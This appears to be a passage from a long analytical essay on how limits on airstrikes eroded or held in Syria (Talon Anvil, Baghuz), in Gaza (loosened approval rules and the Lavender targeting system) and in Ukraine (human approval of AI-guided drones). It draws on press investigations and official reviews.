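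The cell could do this without a change in the rules, which leave officers to judge what counts as hostile intent. A former task force officer told The New York Times that the unit interpreted the rules so broadly that a car driving miles from friendly forces could sometimes qualify as a threat. Philipps said the cell also claimed self-defence against people far behind the lines who were only tenuously connected to supplying Islamic State.

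In March 2017 the cell was preparing for an SDF advance along the Euphrates. It told a drone crew that it wanted to use up all the aircraft's weapons that morning. The crew saw no movement in the village of Karama and wanted to watch for a few hours, but the cell ordered a 500-pound bomb on a building it believed was a command centre. Women and children stumbled out, and the crew counted more than two dozen people dead or badly hurt. Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, told the reporters that no such strike had happened. Philipps did not say whether the cell had recorded the strike as self-defence, but the advance was still a week away, so there seems to have been time to wait.

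Members of the cell served for only about three months at a time. People who worked with them told Philipps that bad strikes sometimes came in clusters, perhaps because a new team was learning what was too aggressive. When a team left, the cell could lose any restraint that team had learned from its mistakes.

Some pilots refused to drop bombs, and intelligence analysts in the United States argued with the cell over a secure phone line. CIA officers complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that in about ten incidents the task force had hit targets knowing that civilians would die. The inspector general's report is top secret, but the former task force officer said it found every strike legal.

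Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who helped write a 2018 report on civilian casualties, told the newspaper that the casualty rate in Syria rose significantly in each year that Talon Anvil operated. He said it was ten times the rate of similar operations in Afghanistan, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

### Twelve minutes at Baghuz

By March 2019 Islamic State held only a crowded camp beside the Euphrates at Baghuz, in eastern Syria, where its remaining fighters were with thousands of family members. Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021) reproduces Central Command's account of 18 March and adds critical notes. As many as 200 fighters attacked at about 4 am, and the Syrian Democratic Forces suffered more than 30 casualties over the next several hours. By mid-morning American drones had fired all their missiles, and most of the drones had left.

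After 10 am SDF fighters reported that one of their positions was about to be overrun and asked for air strikes. They said the area was clear of civilians, and the nearest American troops said they could see none. The task force had one drone overhead, with a standard-definition camera, and an officer watching its video saw no civilians either. He authorised strikes by an F-15, and the strike log recorded them as self-defence.

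A second drone was filming the same ground in high definition and sending the video to the air operations centre in Qatar. The task force did not know the drone was there, and it worked in such secrecy that the staff in Qatar did not know a strike was coming. They saw women and children sheltering by the river bank, and two or three men with rifles who did not appear to be fighting. Then a bomb landed in the crowd. "We just dropped on 50 women and children," an analyst typed. A few minutes later the F-15 bombed the survivors, and the whole attack took twelve minutes.

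The deliberate process might have prevented this mistake, because it gave analysts time to study a target and brought in people outside the unit. The commander could not have waited hours while the SDF position was in danger, but a single message to Qatar would have been much quicker. Central Command later required high-definition video for similar strikes and told the strike cell to coordinate with any surveillance aircraft in the area. Just Security points out that this shows such checks were feasible even in self-defence.

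### Who investigated

The task force assessed its own strike and found it lawful. Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer in Qatar, thought it might be a war crime. He ordered the crews to preserve their video and reported the strike to his superiors. He also warned that the unit appeared to be adding details to the strike log to justify the claim of self-defence. His commanders did not open an investigation, and Air Force criminal investigators told him they probably would not either.

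In August 2019 Korsak complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. Gene Tate, an evaluator there, and his colleagues found the allegation extremely credible. Tate said that his supervisors would not alert the authorities, that every mention of Baghuz disappeared from the office's report, and that he was forced out in October 2020. The office disputes this, saying it alerted Central Command soon after the complaint and told criminal investigators in October 2020, fourteen months after the complaint.

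The task force sent its findings to headquarters in Baghdad and Florida, where senior officers never reviewed them. Central Command called this an administrative oversight. The strike remained officially under investigation until reporters asked about it in 2021.

### The Army's review

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then appointed General Michael Garrett to examine the case. Garrett's team of 20 reviewed 124 documents and 29 hours of video. U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (2022) summarises his conclusions, which largely clear the task force. He found that the ground commander had confirmed the threat to the SDF, had been told repeatedly that no civilians were present, and had acted within the rules of engagement and the law of war. He also found that some of the commander's information was wrong through no fault of the commander's own.

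Garrett found numerous breaches of reporting policy at several levels of command, which delayed the case and gave the impression that the Pentagon did not take it seriously. He found no evidence that anyone had meant to conceal the strike, and he judged Korsak's complaint unsubstantiated. The Pentagon disciplined nobody. Its spokesman, John Kirby, apologised for the loss of innocent life and, according to VOA, told reporters that the commander had made the best decisions he could with the information he had.

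The review warrants some caution. Garrett had headed the Army's command for the region until ten days before the strike (Army Times, 2021). The count of the dead also changed. In November 2021 Central Command said 80 people had died: 16 fighters, four civilians and 60 others whom it could not classify. Six months later the Pentagon counted 52 enemy dead and, again, four civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*. Human Rights Watch (2022) criticised the review for defining combatants too loosely.

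Garrett examined only one day's strikes, so even if he was right about Baghuz, his findings do not show whether the task force was justified in claiming self-defence in four out of five strikes.

### The case for fast approval

Bryant rejects the charge that strike cells bypassed the rules. He says the rules allowed self-defence strikes because deliberate approval is too slow for troops under attack, and he argues that more American and allied fighters would have died without these strikes. The SDF's losses that morning at Baghuz make his argument hard to dismiss.

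He also denies that a claim of self-defence must be false if the target was miles from the front. Artillery can threaten troops from miles away, and so can a column of gun trucks driving towards them. He writes that a car on a road would never justify a self-defence strike by itself, but it might if intercepted calls or other intelligence showed that the people inside were hostile.

His artillery example is convincing. He is less convincing when he also counts as self-defence a strike on a commander who was responsible for past attacks and was coordinating more. The commander may be a lawful target, but unless his next attack is imminent, there may be time for a deliberate review. If experienced operators regard that case as ordinary self-defence, the exception can cover much of a war without anyone acting in bad faith.

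Philipps also reported that people who defended the cell argued that its aggressive bombing helped to drive out Islamic State in about four years. They said a more careful campaign might have taken eight, and the longer occupation could have harmed more civilians than the bombs did. Nobody can test this argument directly, but it would better justify an open decision to accept more risk than a broad reading of self-defence.

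Senior commanders did make one such open decision when they moved the authority to approve strikes down to commanders on the scene, to keep up with the offensive. Bryant cites a 2018 military review, which found that this delegation did not directly cause an increase in civilian casualties. But the review's figures, as The Cipher Brief describes them, end in December 2017, about a year before the share of self-defence claims reached 80%. Delegation also differs from a claim of self-defence, which removes much of the scrutiny of a strike rather than changing who approves it.

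### RAND's evidence from Raqqa

The Pentagon asked RAND, an American research organisation, to study the battle for Raqqa, the Syrian city that Islamic State treated as its capital. The SDF captured the city between June and October 2017 with American air and artillery support. The researchers interviewed more than 80 people and read strike logs and casualty assessments. *Civilian Casualties*, from Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, reprints RAND's essay on the results.

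Most of the strikes were "dynamic", meaning nobody had planned them well in advance. SDF fighters pinned down by snipers often called for them, which could leave American planners only minutes to look for civilians. Drones could not see families sheltering in basements. The SDF often preferred to bring down a whole building rather than lose fighters searching it for one sniper. CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians* reports RAND's finding that self-defence strikes for the SDF increased the risk to civilians, because the coalition had little time and limited intelligence.

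The Pentagon acknowledged 178 civilian deaths in the battle, while outside organisations identified 744 people whose deaths they attributed to American strikes. RAND blames the toll partly on self-defence claims, but also on the decision to encircle the city, which trapped civilians inside, and on the shortage of American troops on the ground. It did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war. Military Times (2022) quotes its finding that the Pentagon had followed its own policies, which go beyond what the law requires.

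RAND's study therefore supports part of the case against Talon Anvil. It confirms that fast strikes in support of allies were more dangerous for civilians, but it does not show that commanders in Raqqa invented the threats.

### A strict rule that covers fewer strikes

Harm can rise while both sets of rules stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 100 deliberate strikes and 5 in 100 self-defence strikes kill civilians. If 20% of strikes are self-defence, an average of 1.8 in every 100 strikes kill civilians. If the share rises to 80%, the average rises to 4.2. An inspector who checked only the deliberate strikes would find full compliance in both cases.

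Talon Anvil had a reason to claim self-defence whenever a target was doubtful, since a request for a deliberate strike might be refused. This resembles Rasmussen's account of people finding the way of working that takes the least effort. The unit also assessed its own strikes, so it was poorly placed to learn that a self-defence claim had been wrong. In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Marguiles (2025) concludes that certain targeting units relied excessively on self-defence and so bypassed limits imposed by senior commanders and civilian officials.

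A written rule allowed self-defence strikes, but only the commander's discretion kept him from using them on a target that could wait. The evidence that this limit eroded is incomplete. It comes largely from anonymous officials, and no one has published the share of strikes claimed as self-defence at the start of the war. Heavier fighting by the SDF would also have raised the share.

### What a log of claims would have shown

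The military had some of the necessary data, since the Baghuz log recorded the type of strike, but it was poor at combining its records. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini et al., 2022), an assessment that Congress required, found that the military usually treated each investigation as a separate event and that its strike data could be incomplete. The assessment recommended a standard report on civilian harm. This would help the military learn from bad strikes, but to detect a shift towards self-defence strikes, headquarters would also need to count the strikes in which nobody reported harm.

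A monthly count of self-defence claims could have given an early warning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a unit makes 50 strikes a month and normally claims self-defence for 30% of them, or 15. If the true rate had not changed and the strikes were independent, a month with 25 or more claims would occur by chance only about once in 400 months. A commander who saw that many could ask for an explanation straight away.

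To tell looser claims from heavier fighting, the log would need a few more facts about each strike:

- who was in danger, how far away the target was, and whether it was firing
- how long the unit had watched the target before striking
- whether anyone had already refused a deliberate strike on it

The fighting would probably explain a rise in self-defence claims if attacks on the SDF rose too. If attacks stayed level, and the targets were farther away or had been under observation for hours, the unit was probably stretching the exception. Repeated claims after refusals would be the clearest sign of this.

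The unit could not keep this log alone. Korsak suspected that someone had added a justification after the Baghuz strike, so the reason for each claim would need a time stamp from before the bomb fell. Someone outside the task force would also have to compare a sample of entries with the video. Casualty reports from outside the military would matter too. McNerney and colleagues note that external sources reported 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017.

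## Strike approval by mid-ranking officers in Gaza

Unlike Talon Anvil, which got around the rules for ordinary strikes by claiming an exception, the Israeli military loosened the rules themselves in Gaza. It did so within hours of the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostage. Mid-ranking officers gained authority they had never had, and much of the checking came to depend on whoever was handling the target.

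Most of what outsiders know about these orders comes from a December 2024 New York Times investigation. According to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*, seven reporters interviewed more than 100 people, including senior military officials. The military told the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement but had followed the law.

### The orders of October 2023

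Before the war, Israeli intelligence kept a "target bank", a list of people and places for the air force to strike. According to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate the target before it went on the list.

Accounts of the old limits on civilian deaths differ, but all the figures are low. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the New York Times, says that in earlier Gaza wars the air force struck only if it knew no civilians would die. The newspaper also says that officers could sometimes risk killing up to five civilians and, rarely, ten. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told the Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for one high-level militant.

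Israel Hayom (2024) reports that an order at 1 pm on 7 October gave mid-ranking officers wider authority to strike Hamas targets. According to Dawn, they could now risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The targets included thousands of junior fighters whom earlier campaigns had not focused on, and officers no longer had to wait until a fighter was alone outside his home. Common Dreams reports that an order of 8 October let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and describes this as the end of an earlier limit. Commanders approved strikes on a few Hamas leaders that put more than 100 civilians at risk.

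The military also used fewer "roof knocks", which warn people to leave a building, and often did not review civilian harm after a strike. It fired about 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, or roughly 600 a day. The monitoring group Airwars counted at least 5,139 civilians killed in 25 days of October 2023, nearly four times as many as in any month of the other conflicts it has documented.

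Officers could still turn down a strike that endangered 20 people to kill one junior fighter, so any limit below 20 was left to their discretion.

### How Lavender produced names

The longer target list included junior fighters, and the military did not know who most of them were. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reported that the military turned to a machine-learning system called Lavender to identify them. The magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, interviewed six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war.

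Lavender learned from data about known members of the armed groups Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for similar patterns among most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. Changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, which ran from 1 to 100. Officers set the score above which someone became a potential target, and at its peak the system marked about 37,000 people. Lavender only recommended names. A separate program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, and the air force usually bombed the house at night.

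About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check could not catch the mistake B. described as the most common, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man.

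The 90% figure also depended on where officers set the score threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, they attacked people with lower scores. These people resembled known militants less closely, so mistakes were probably more common among them than in the sample.

The limit on civilian deaths put far more people at risk than Lavender's errors did. If the air force bombed 100 marked men at home, with 15 civilians in each house, the strikes would endanger 1,500 civilians. At an error rate of 10%, Lavender would have picked the wrong man 10 times. Commanders chose the limit, which supports the argument in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*.

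### Which claims have independent support

The evidence is strongest for the civilian limit. The New York Times interviewed soldiers and reviewed dozens of military records. Two of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine gave figures of 15 and 20, and Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the number at about 15. Three people described Lavender's scoring to the Washington Post, and another said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

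The 20-second figure has weaker support because it comes only from B. The Guardian also published an account, which Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* summarises, but it contains some of the same quotations, so it probably draws on the same interviews.

The officers also contradict one another. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war. But others said the army did not approve the automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks in. Each officer may have seen only part of the system, and readers cannot check which part because the officers are anonymous. They have good reason to be, since describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

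### Minutes for one name, hours for another

In the first weeks, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the military's targeting centre. According to the Washington Post, they took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation. That range also includes recommendations from the Gospel, a system that suggests buildings and other structures to strike. Five hours is 900 times B.'s 20 seconds. Some of the variation came from policy rather than personal choice. One officer told +972 Magazine that it was worth spending an analyst's time on a senior commander but not on a junior militant.

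But soldiers also treated the same kind of target differently. Before the war, the military required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction. It cut this to one when the war began. An intelligence officer told the Post that some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another source accepted halving the work in wartime but objected that they "sometimes cut all the work".

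Individual officers also decided how many people to pursue. One told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 names to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The decision made sense to him then, but he later thought it was a serious one for someone at his level to make.

A reservist called David told the London Review of Books about a similar change across his whole unit. The unit had monitored people in Gaza, many of them uninvolved in Hamas's military operations, and began choosing targets as soon as the war started. Its commander wanted to show the military's leaders some success, so the unit lowered its standards.

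The New York Times found that some commanders tried hard to maintain standards, although five senior officers described the prevailing mood with a slang phrase for attacking without restraint. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders. Nobody has published how many recommendations each unit rejected, so it is unknown how common the careful officers were.

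Operational pressure worked against those who checked targets carefully. B. said that superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets. RUSI, citing +972 Magazine, reports that the army also stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants, so analysts had little chance of learning whether a careful check had saved anyone. Senior commanders could not easily compensate for a hasty check, because the intelligence reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person.

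B. defended relying on the software. He and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A grieving officer's judgement may indeed not protect civilians, but that doesn't justify skipping a check on who was carrying the phone.

### Limits that went down and up

B. said the number of civilians his team could risk for each junior militant was 15 in the first week, fell to five, and then rose again. When the limit was five, he said, they could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. A written limit therefore restrained officers who were under heavy pressure to attack, at least until someone above them raised it. Another officer, A., remembered that the limit was 20 for most of his service and was reduced only later.

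According to +972 Magazine's sources, by April 2024 the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. Bombing had also destroyed or damaged most homes and driven out almost the entire population, so software that linked people to houses no longer worked well. E. thought the main reason was to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. None of these explanations involves officers choosing to be more cautious again. The New York Times found that the military had tightened some rules again but still accepted more civilian deaths than before the war.

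A much stricter change came in August 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Gaza strikes to require chief of staff's approval amid policy changes* cites an Army Radio report that all strikes in Gaza would need approval from the chief of staff, the head of the military. Until then, division commanders could approve them. A military spokesperson attributed the change to the country's political leaders.

Officers told Ben Kimon (2026), in *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'*, that weeks earlier their forces had carried out targeted killings every day, sometimes several a day. Now they had to ask for approval and wait if they saw armed men beyond the "yellow line", the edge of the area that Israel controls, and several days had passed without a strike. One officer explained that when you don't have to ask too high up, "you act, and it happens quickly". A longer-term decline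 in the number of targets, which Army Radio also mentioned, would not explain such an abrupt stop.

The new rule exempts threats to troops, so a battalion commander can still fire on them without asking for approval. If officers began to read "threat" more broadly, strikes could resume under that exemption, as they did in Syria.

### The military's account and the law

The Israeli military denies using AI to decide who is a militant. It told +972 Magazine that its systems are "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst must independently verify every target. It also denied having a kill list of 37,000 people. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan support this account, saying that tools such as Lavender are only a preliminary step and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations. RUSI doubts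 that a lawyer can have examined every strike rigorously, given how many there were early in the war. Mimran told the Washington Post that AI had transformed the pace of targeting, but he did not think it had transformed the quality.

The legal dispute is mainly about proportionality. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It sets no numerical limit, so someone has to judge each case. Critics argue that a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior fighter replaces that judgment. A. said that in practice the principle of proportionality did not exist.

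The military replies that it assesses the advantage and the civilian harm of each strike individually. It also says that Hamas places fighters and weapons among civilians, which limits the precautions the military can take. The six officers who spoke to +972 Magazine partly agreed with this description of Hamas. A junior fighter is a lawful target, and the law does not require roof knocks.

American forces also used fixed numbers. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the war against Islamic State, said that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike that might kill 15 civilians. By A.'s account, Israeli officers could approve strikes that might kill up to 20 without asking anyone. Such a ceiling is compatible with proportionality if the officer still weighs each strike below it, but that depended on the officer.

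### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

An Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025) found that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence nearly 200 times as much as before the October 7 attack. This figure does not measure how carefully officers checked the AI's results.

In August 2026 the military announced the results of its reviews of five incidents. It opened criminal investigations into two: the killing of Hind Rajab, six of her relatives and two paramedics in January 2024, and the killing of 15 medical and rescue workers in March 2025. It found no basis for a criminal investigation of the other three, including the strike that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024. The earliest incident was in November 2023, so the reviews do not cover how officers used their new authority in October 2023.

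i24NEWS's *IDF investigates 5 incidents in which civilians were killed during Gaza war* (2026) reports that the military's fact-finding body has reviewed about 150 incidents since the war began. The body's record before the war suggests that few will lead to prosecutions. Dan Owen's *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended* (2026) reports that 41 of 664 Gaza incidents referred to it before October 2023, or 6%, led to criminal investigations. Owen works for Yesh Din, an Israeli human rights group that monitors the body and considers it a way to avoid accountability. An officer who checked carelessly in 2023 therefore had little reason to fear an investigation.

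### How much of this was erosion

Commanders ordered most of the changes. They raised the number of civilians whom officers could put at risk, gave mid-ranking officers more authority, cut the required corroboration from two pieces to one, and approved Lavender's lists. They had the authority to do this, and military records document at least part of it, so the changes were closer to revision than to erosion. It is doubtful, though, how well anyone examined the risk. The first order came on the day of the attack, and although the army tested a sample of Lavender's names, +972 Magazine reports no comparison with analysts' mistakes under the old procedure.

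The clearest departures from the new orders came from the soldiers who skipped the one piece of corroboration the rule still required. B.'s team may also have departed from them. He said they checked Lavender's output for mistakes at first, but "at some point" relied on it and confirmed only the target's sex. He did not say whether anyone ordered this.

The military's denial, if accurate, strengthens the case for erosion. If its directives required an independent examination of every target throughout the war, officers who spent seconds on a name were ignoring a formal rule, apparently on a large scale. If nobody required more of them, as the officers say, any further checking was left to their discretion, and many of them did not do it.

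B.'s remark is also one of the few signs that officers gradually became less careful. Most of the other testimony compares units or officers during the same few weeks. It shows that a civilian's safety depended on who was on shift, but not whether officers who started out careful became less so. Records of how long each officer spent on each name and how many names they rejected could settle this, if the military kept them.

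## Human approval of drone strikes as a custom in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone units kept a person in charge of each strike without any order requiring it, whereas Israeli orders in Gaza set out who could approve a strike. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government now at CSIS, described the Ukrainian practice in the center's early 2025 paper *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The military officials and drone makers she interviewed wanted software to take over as much navigation and target recognition as possible, but a person still decided whether to attack.

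Bondar explained the reason for this custom to Scott Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Every branch of the military she had spoken to said it did not trust the technology yet. In one case, software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but those who saw the mistake decided they could not leave such decisions to a machine. Bondar called human approval a safety measure more than an ethical one.

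No law or regulation required human approval. The only official document she knew of was a white paper without legal force, in which the government promised not to limit military AI. According to the International Bar Association's *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, the government reasoned that restrictions would put Ukraine at a disadvantage against Russia.

### Distrust as a safety limit

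People in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments tended to find near misses reassuring. The Ukrainians treated their near miss as a disaster that almost happened, perhaps because the victim would have been one of their own.

Soldiers have less reason to distrust software when its mistakes hurt somebody else. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent in *AI drones in Ukraine* that onboard software could tell a tank from a person, but could not reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. A unit could avoid most friendly fire by switching the software on only beyond its own lines. The unit would then lose its main reason to distrust the software, even though the software would be no better at recognising civilians.

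If the software improves, a commander may be right to relax the limit. But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer errors, because the number of strikes may rise. Suppose a unit's pilots make 10 strikes a week and choose the wrong target once in 100 strikes, or once every ten weeks. If software with the same error rate allows 100 strikes a week, the unit will hit the wrong target once a week. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian drone companies, told the Kyiv Independent that he hopes full autonomy will multiply the country's drone forces "by a factor of 100".

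A unit also has to keep seeing the software's mistakes to go on distrusting it. People noticed the misclassified soldier because somebody was checking the software's output. If a unit stopped checking, it would hear about fewer mistakes and might conclude that the software had improved.

### Why jamming makes approval costly

A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching video from its camera. One radio signal carries the video to the pilot and another carries the pilot's commands to the drone. Jammers drown out both signals with noise. Armies put jammers around valuable targets such as command bunkers and artillery, so the link often fails near the end of the flight. Hills and the curvature of the Earth can also block the signals.

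Terminal guidance flies the drone over that last stretch. The pilot marks an object on the screen while the video still works, and the drone steers itself towards the object even if the link fails. Simple versions follow a patch of pixels and may lose a truck that drives into shadow. For about $70, one of Azhnyuk's companies sells a module that recognises the truck itself.

CSIS reports that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% without it. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* puts the price of an attack drone at as little as $400. At that price, a unit spends about $2,700 on drones per hit if the hit rate is 15%, and about $630 if a $70 autonomous navigation module raises the rate to 75%. These figures are rough because CSIS relied on interviews with the military and with companies that sell the technology.

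A unit can make this saving and still have a pilot choose every target. But if the link fails after the drone has locked on, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, even if a bus pulls up beside the target in the last few seconds.

Pilots also have difficulty choosing a target if jamming starts before the drone is close enough for them to see it clearly. Suppose jammers cut the video 3 km from a depot, but the camera shows trucks clearly only from 2 km. The pilot loses the video before being able to identify a truck and approve the strike. The unit then has to let the software choose, unless it gives up the target or uses a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect.

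Approval also requires trained people, and Ukraine is short of them. According to The Cipher Brief, front-line units have 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week.

### What the designers left to the pilot

For The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), C. J. Chivers visited manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units over 18 months. He watched a pilot called Lipa attack a warehouse that Russian drone operators were thought to be using. After jamming had stopped two ordinary drones, Lipa used a Bumblebee, a drone made by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa and his navigator compared the video with a map, agreed on the building and released the drone. It lost its link on the way down but still hit the wall.

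Underdog, a module that attaches to other companies' drones, also requires a person to designate the target. The pilot puts a cursor on an object, looks at a magnified picture of it and approves the attack. NORDA Dynamics, the Ukrainian company that makes Underdog, first tested it on stationary objects and later added the ability to follow moving ones. Early modules could fly the last 400 metres on their own, and by summer 2025 the fifth version of the software could fly the last 2,000 metres.

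The approval step stayed the same through these updates, but pilots could now approve a target from much farther away. At an assumed speed of 20 metres per second, a drone takes 20 seconds to fly 400 metres and 100 seconds to fly 2,000 metres, so people have more time to walk into the blast area after approval. A truck also fills only one twenty-fifth as much of the unmagnified picture at the longer distance, so it is harder to identify.

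Underdog does not start an attack until someone has marked a target, so the approval step works like a technical lock for the pilot. But it does not limit what the pilot can mark. During a demonstration, the test pilot turned the drone around and could have locked it onto the van he was sitting in. For NORDA, the approval step is a discretionary limit, because the company could remove it in an update. Chivers adds that talented programmers anywhere could copy and modify many of these inexpensive systems.

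X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, has automated more of the strike by training software to search for a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, identify it and hit it without a pilot at the controls. A person still decides what kind of object the drone should look for, but may never see the particular one it hits. A storage tank is an easy case because it is large and stays in place, but the company's founder told Chivers that "any tactical equation that has a person in it could have A.I."

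Some designers are uneasy about what they are making. Nazar Bigun, a physicist who co-founded NORDA, said, "I think we created the monster." But he often visits a military cemetery in Lviv and said the visits motivate him to continue. By the end of 2025, his company had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units.

### The "Terminator mode" test

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about an attack from two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) summarises the interview. Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode". They had no link to a pilot, and their software searched for targets and attacked whatever it found. People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple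 of soldiers, one truck".

This evidence is thin. The drones sent back no video, so nobody saw what they attacked, and other weapons could have killed soldiers on such a heavily contested front. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to change its rules on autonomy and is building an air-defence battery of 64 autonomous drones. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). However, he spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, with officials present, which makes it less likely that he invented the story.

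If the test happened, it came before Bondar reported that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. An earlier CSIS study, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, also found that nobody was using AI in fully autonomous modes. Bondar's contacts may not have known about the test, or may not have counted a single experiment as deployment.

Somebody apparently set the custom aside in a test around mid-2024, but the units that Bondar studied were keeping it the following year, so it did not steadily weaken. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that drones fight better with people in the loop. That would explain why the test was not repeated, but no results are public.

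### Looking for the ban

Bondar found no rule, but three reports from 2026 refer to one. Tom's Hardware describes a Ukrainian ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, and says officials were discussing with defence companies how to relax it. Both Small Wars Journal articles say Ukraine prohibits AI or full autonomy in the final stage. None of the reports cites a law, an order or a date. All of them discuss Kokhanovskyy's disclosure, so they may be repeating a single statement.

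The closest thing to a published text of this custom is Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026), which appeared in Ukrainian in December 2025. It says that the choice of target and the moment of attack must both remain under "meaningful human control" when autonomous drones are used. Its checklist forbids launch until the crew has confirmed that the operator keeps the final decision, but a superior commander may authorise a launch anyway.

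But the document only recommends that soldiers study and apply these guidelines. It also cites a "lack of clear regulations" on the use of drones by Ukraine's armed forces. If a binding ban exists, it is therefore probably secret or newer than December 2025. As of early December 2026, no text of such a ban appears to be public.

A complete ban on AI in the final stage would also contradict the Ministry of Defence's September 2026 recommendation to buy six systems designed to fly that stage without a pilot. Officials probably mean that software may guide a drone to its target but may not choose a person to kill. That would fit Bondar's account of a shared position that nobody had made into law. The limit would still depend on the discretion of commanders and manufacturers.

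An order might not last through the war either. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry simplifies UAV rules during martial law* (2025) reports that the ministry suspended parts of four older drone orders because intense fighting had made them impossible to follow. Those orders did not concern autonomy.

### Ukrainian practice in 2026

The ministry based its September recommendations on its first large trial to test terminal guidance systems under the same conditions. According to InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026), a drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without help from the pilot. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven systems passed. The ministry said that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January but that a person decides whether to use the weapon.

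The trial showed that the systems can hit a vehicle, but it is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that hits half the time would pass this test half the time. The published conditions also did not require the drones to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one. That is reasonable if a pilot chooses the target, but passing the trial does not justify letting the software choose it.

Officials have described the long-term aim in different ways. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, told AP in April that the goal was efficiency rather than "100% autonomy". In July he said that Ukraine was not building fully autonomous weapons and that a person still makes the final decision, Euromaidan Press reported. The Cipher Brief describes full drone autonomy as the ultimate objective of Mykhailo Fedorov, who had become defence minister by the time its article was published. Fedorov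 had left office by August, when Meduza's *NYT* (2026) quoted him as saying that Ukraine was testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

The Crimea tests go beyond the custom that Bondar described. They could be a step towards a justified revision of that custom if the armed forces are measuring how often the software picks the wrong target, but the armed forces have not published any such results.

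Ukraine already uses software that attacks other drones with less human approval. The Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. But the custom differs even among interceptors. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes another system that automates 95% of an interception and still has an operator choose the target and order the attack.

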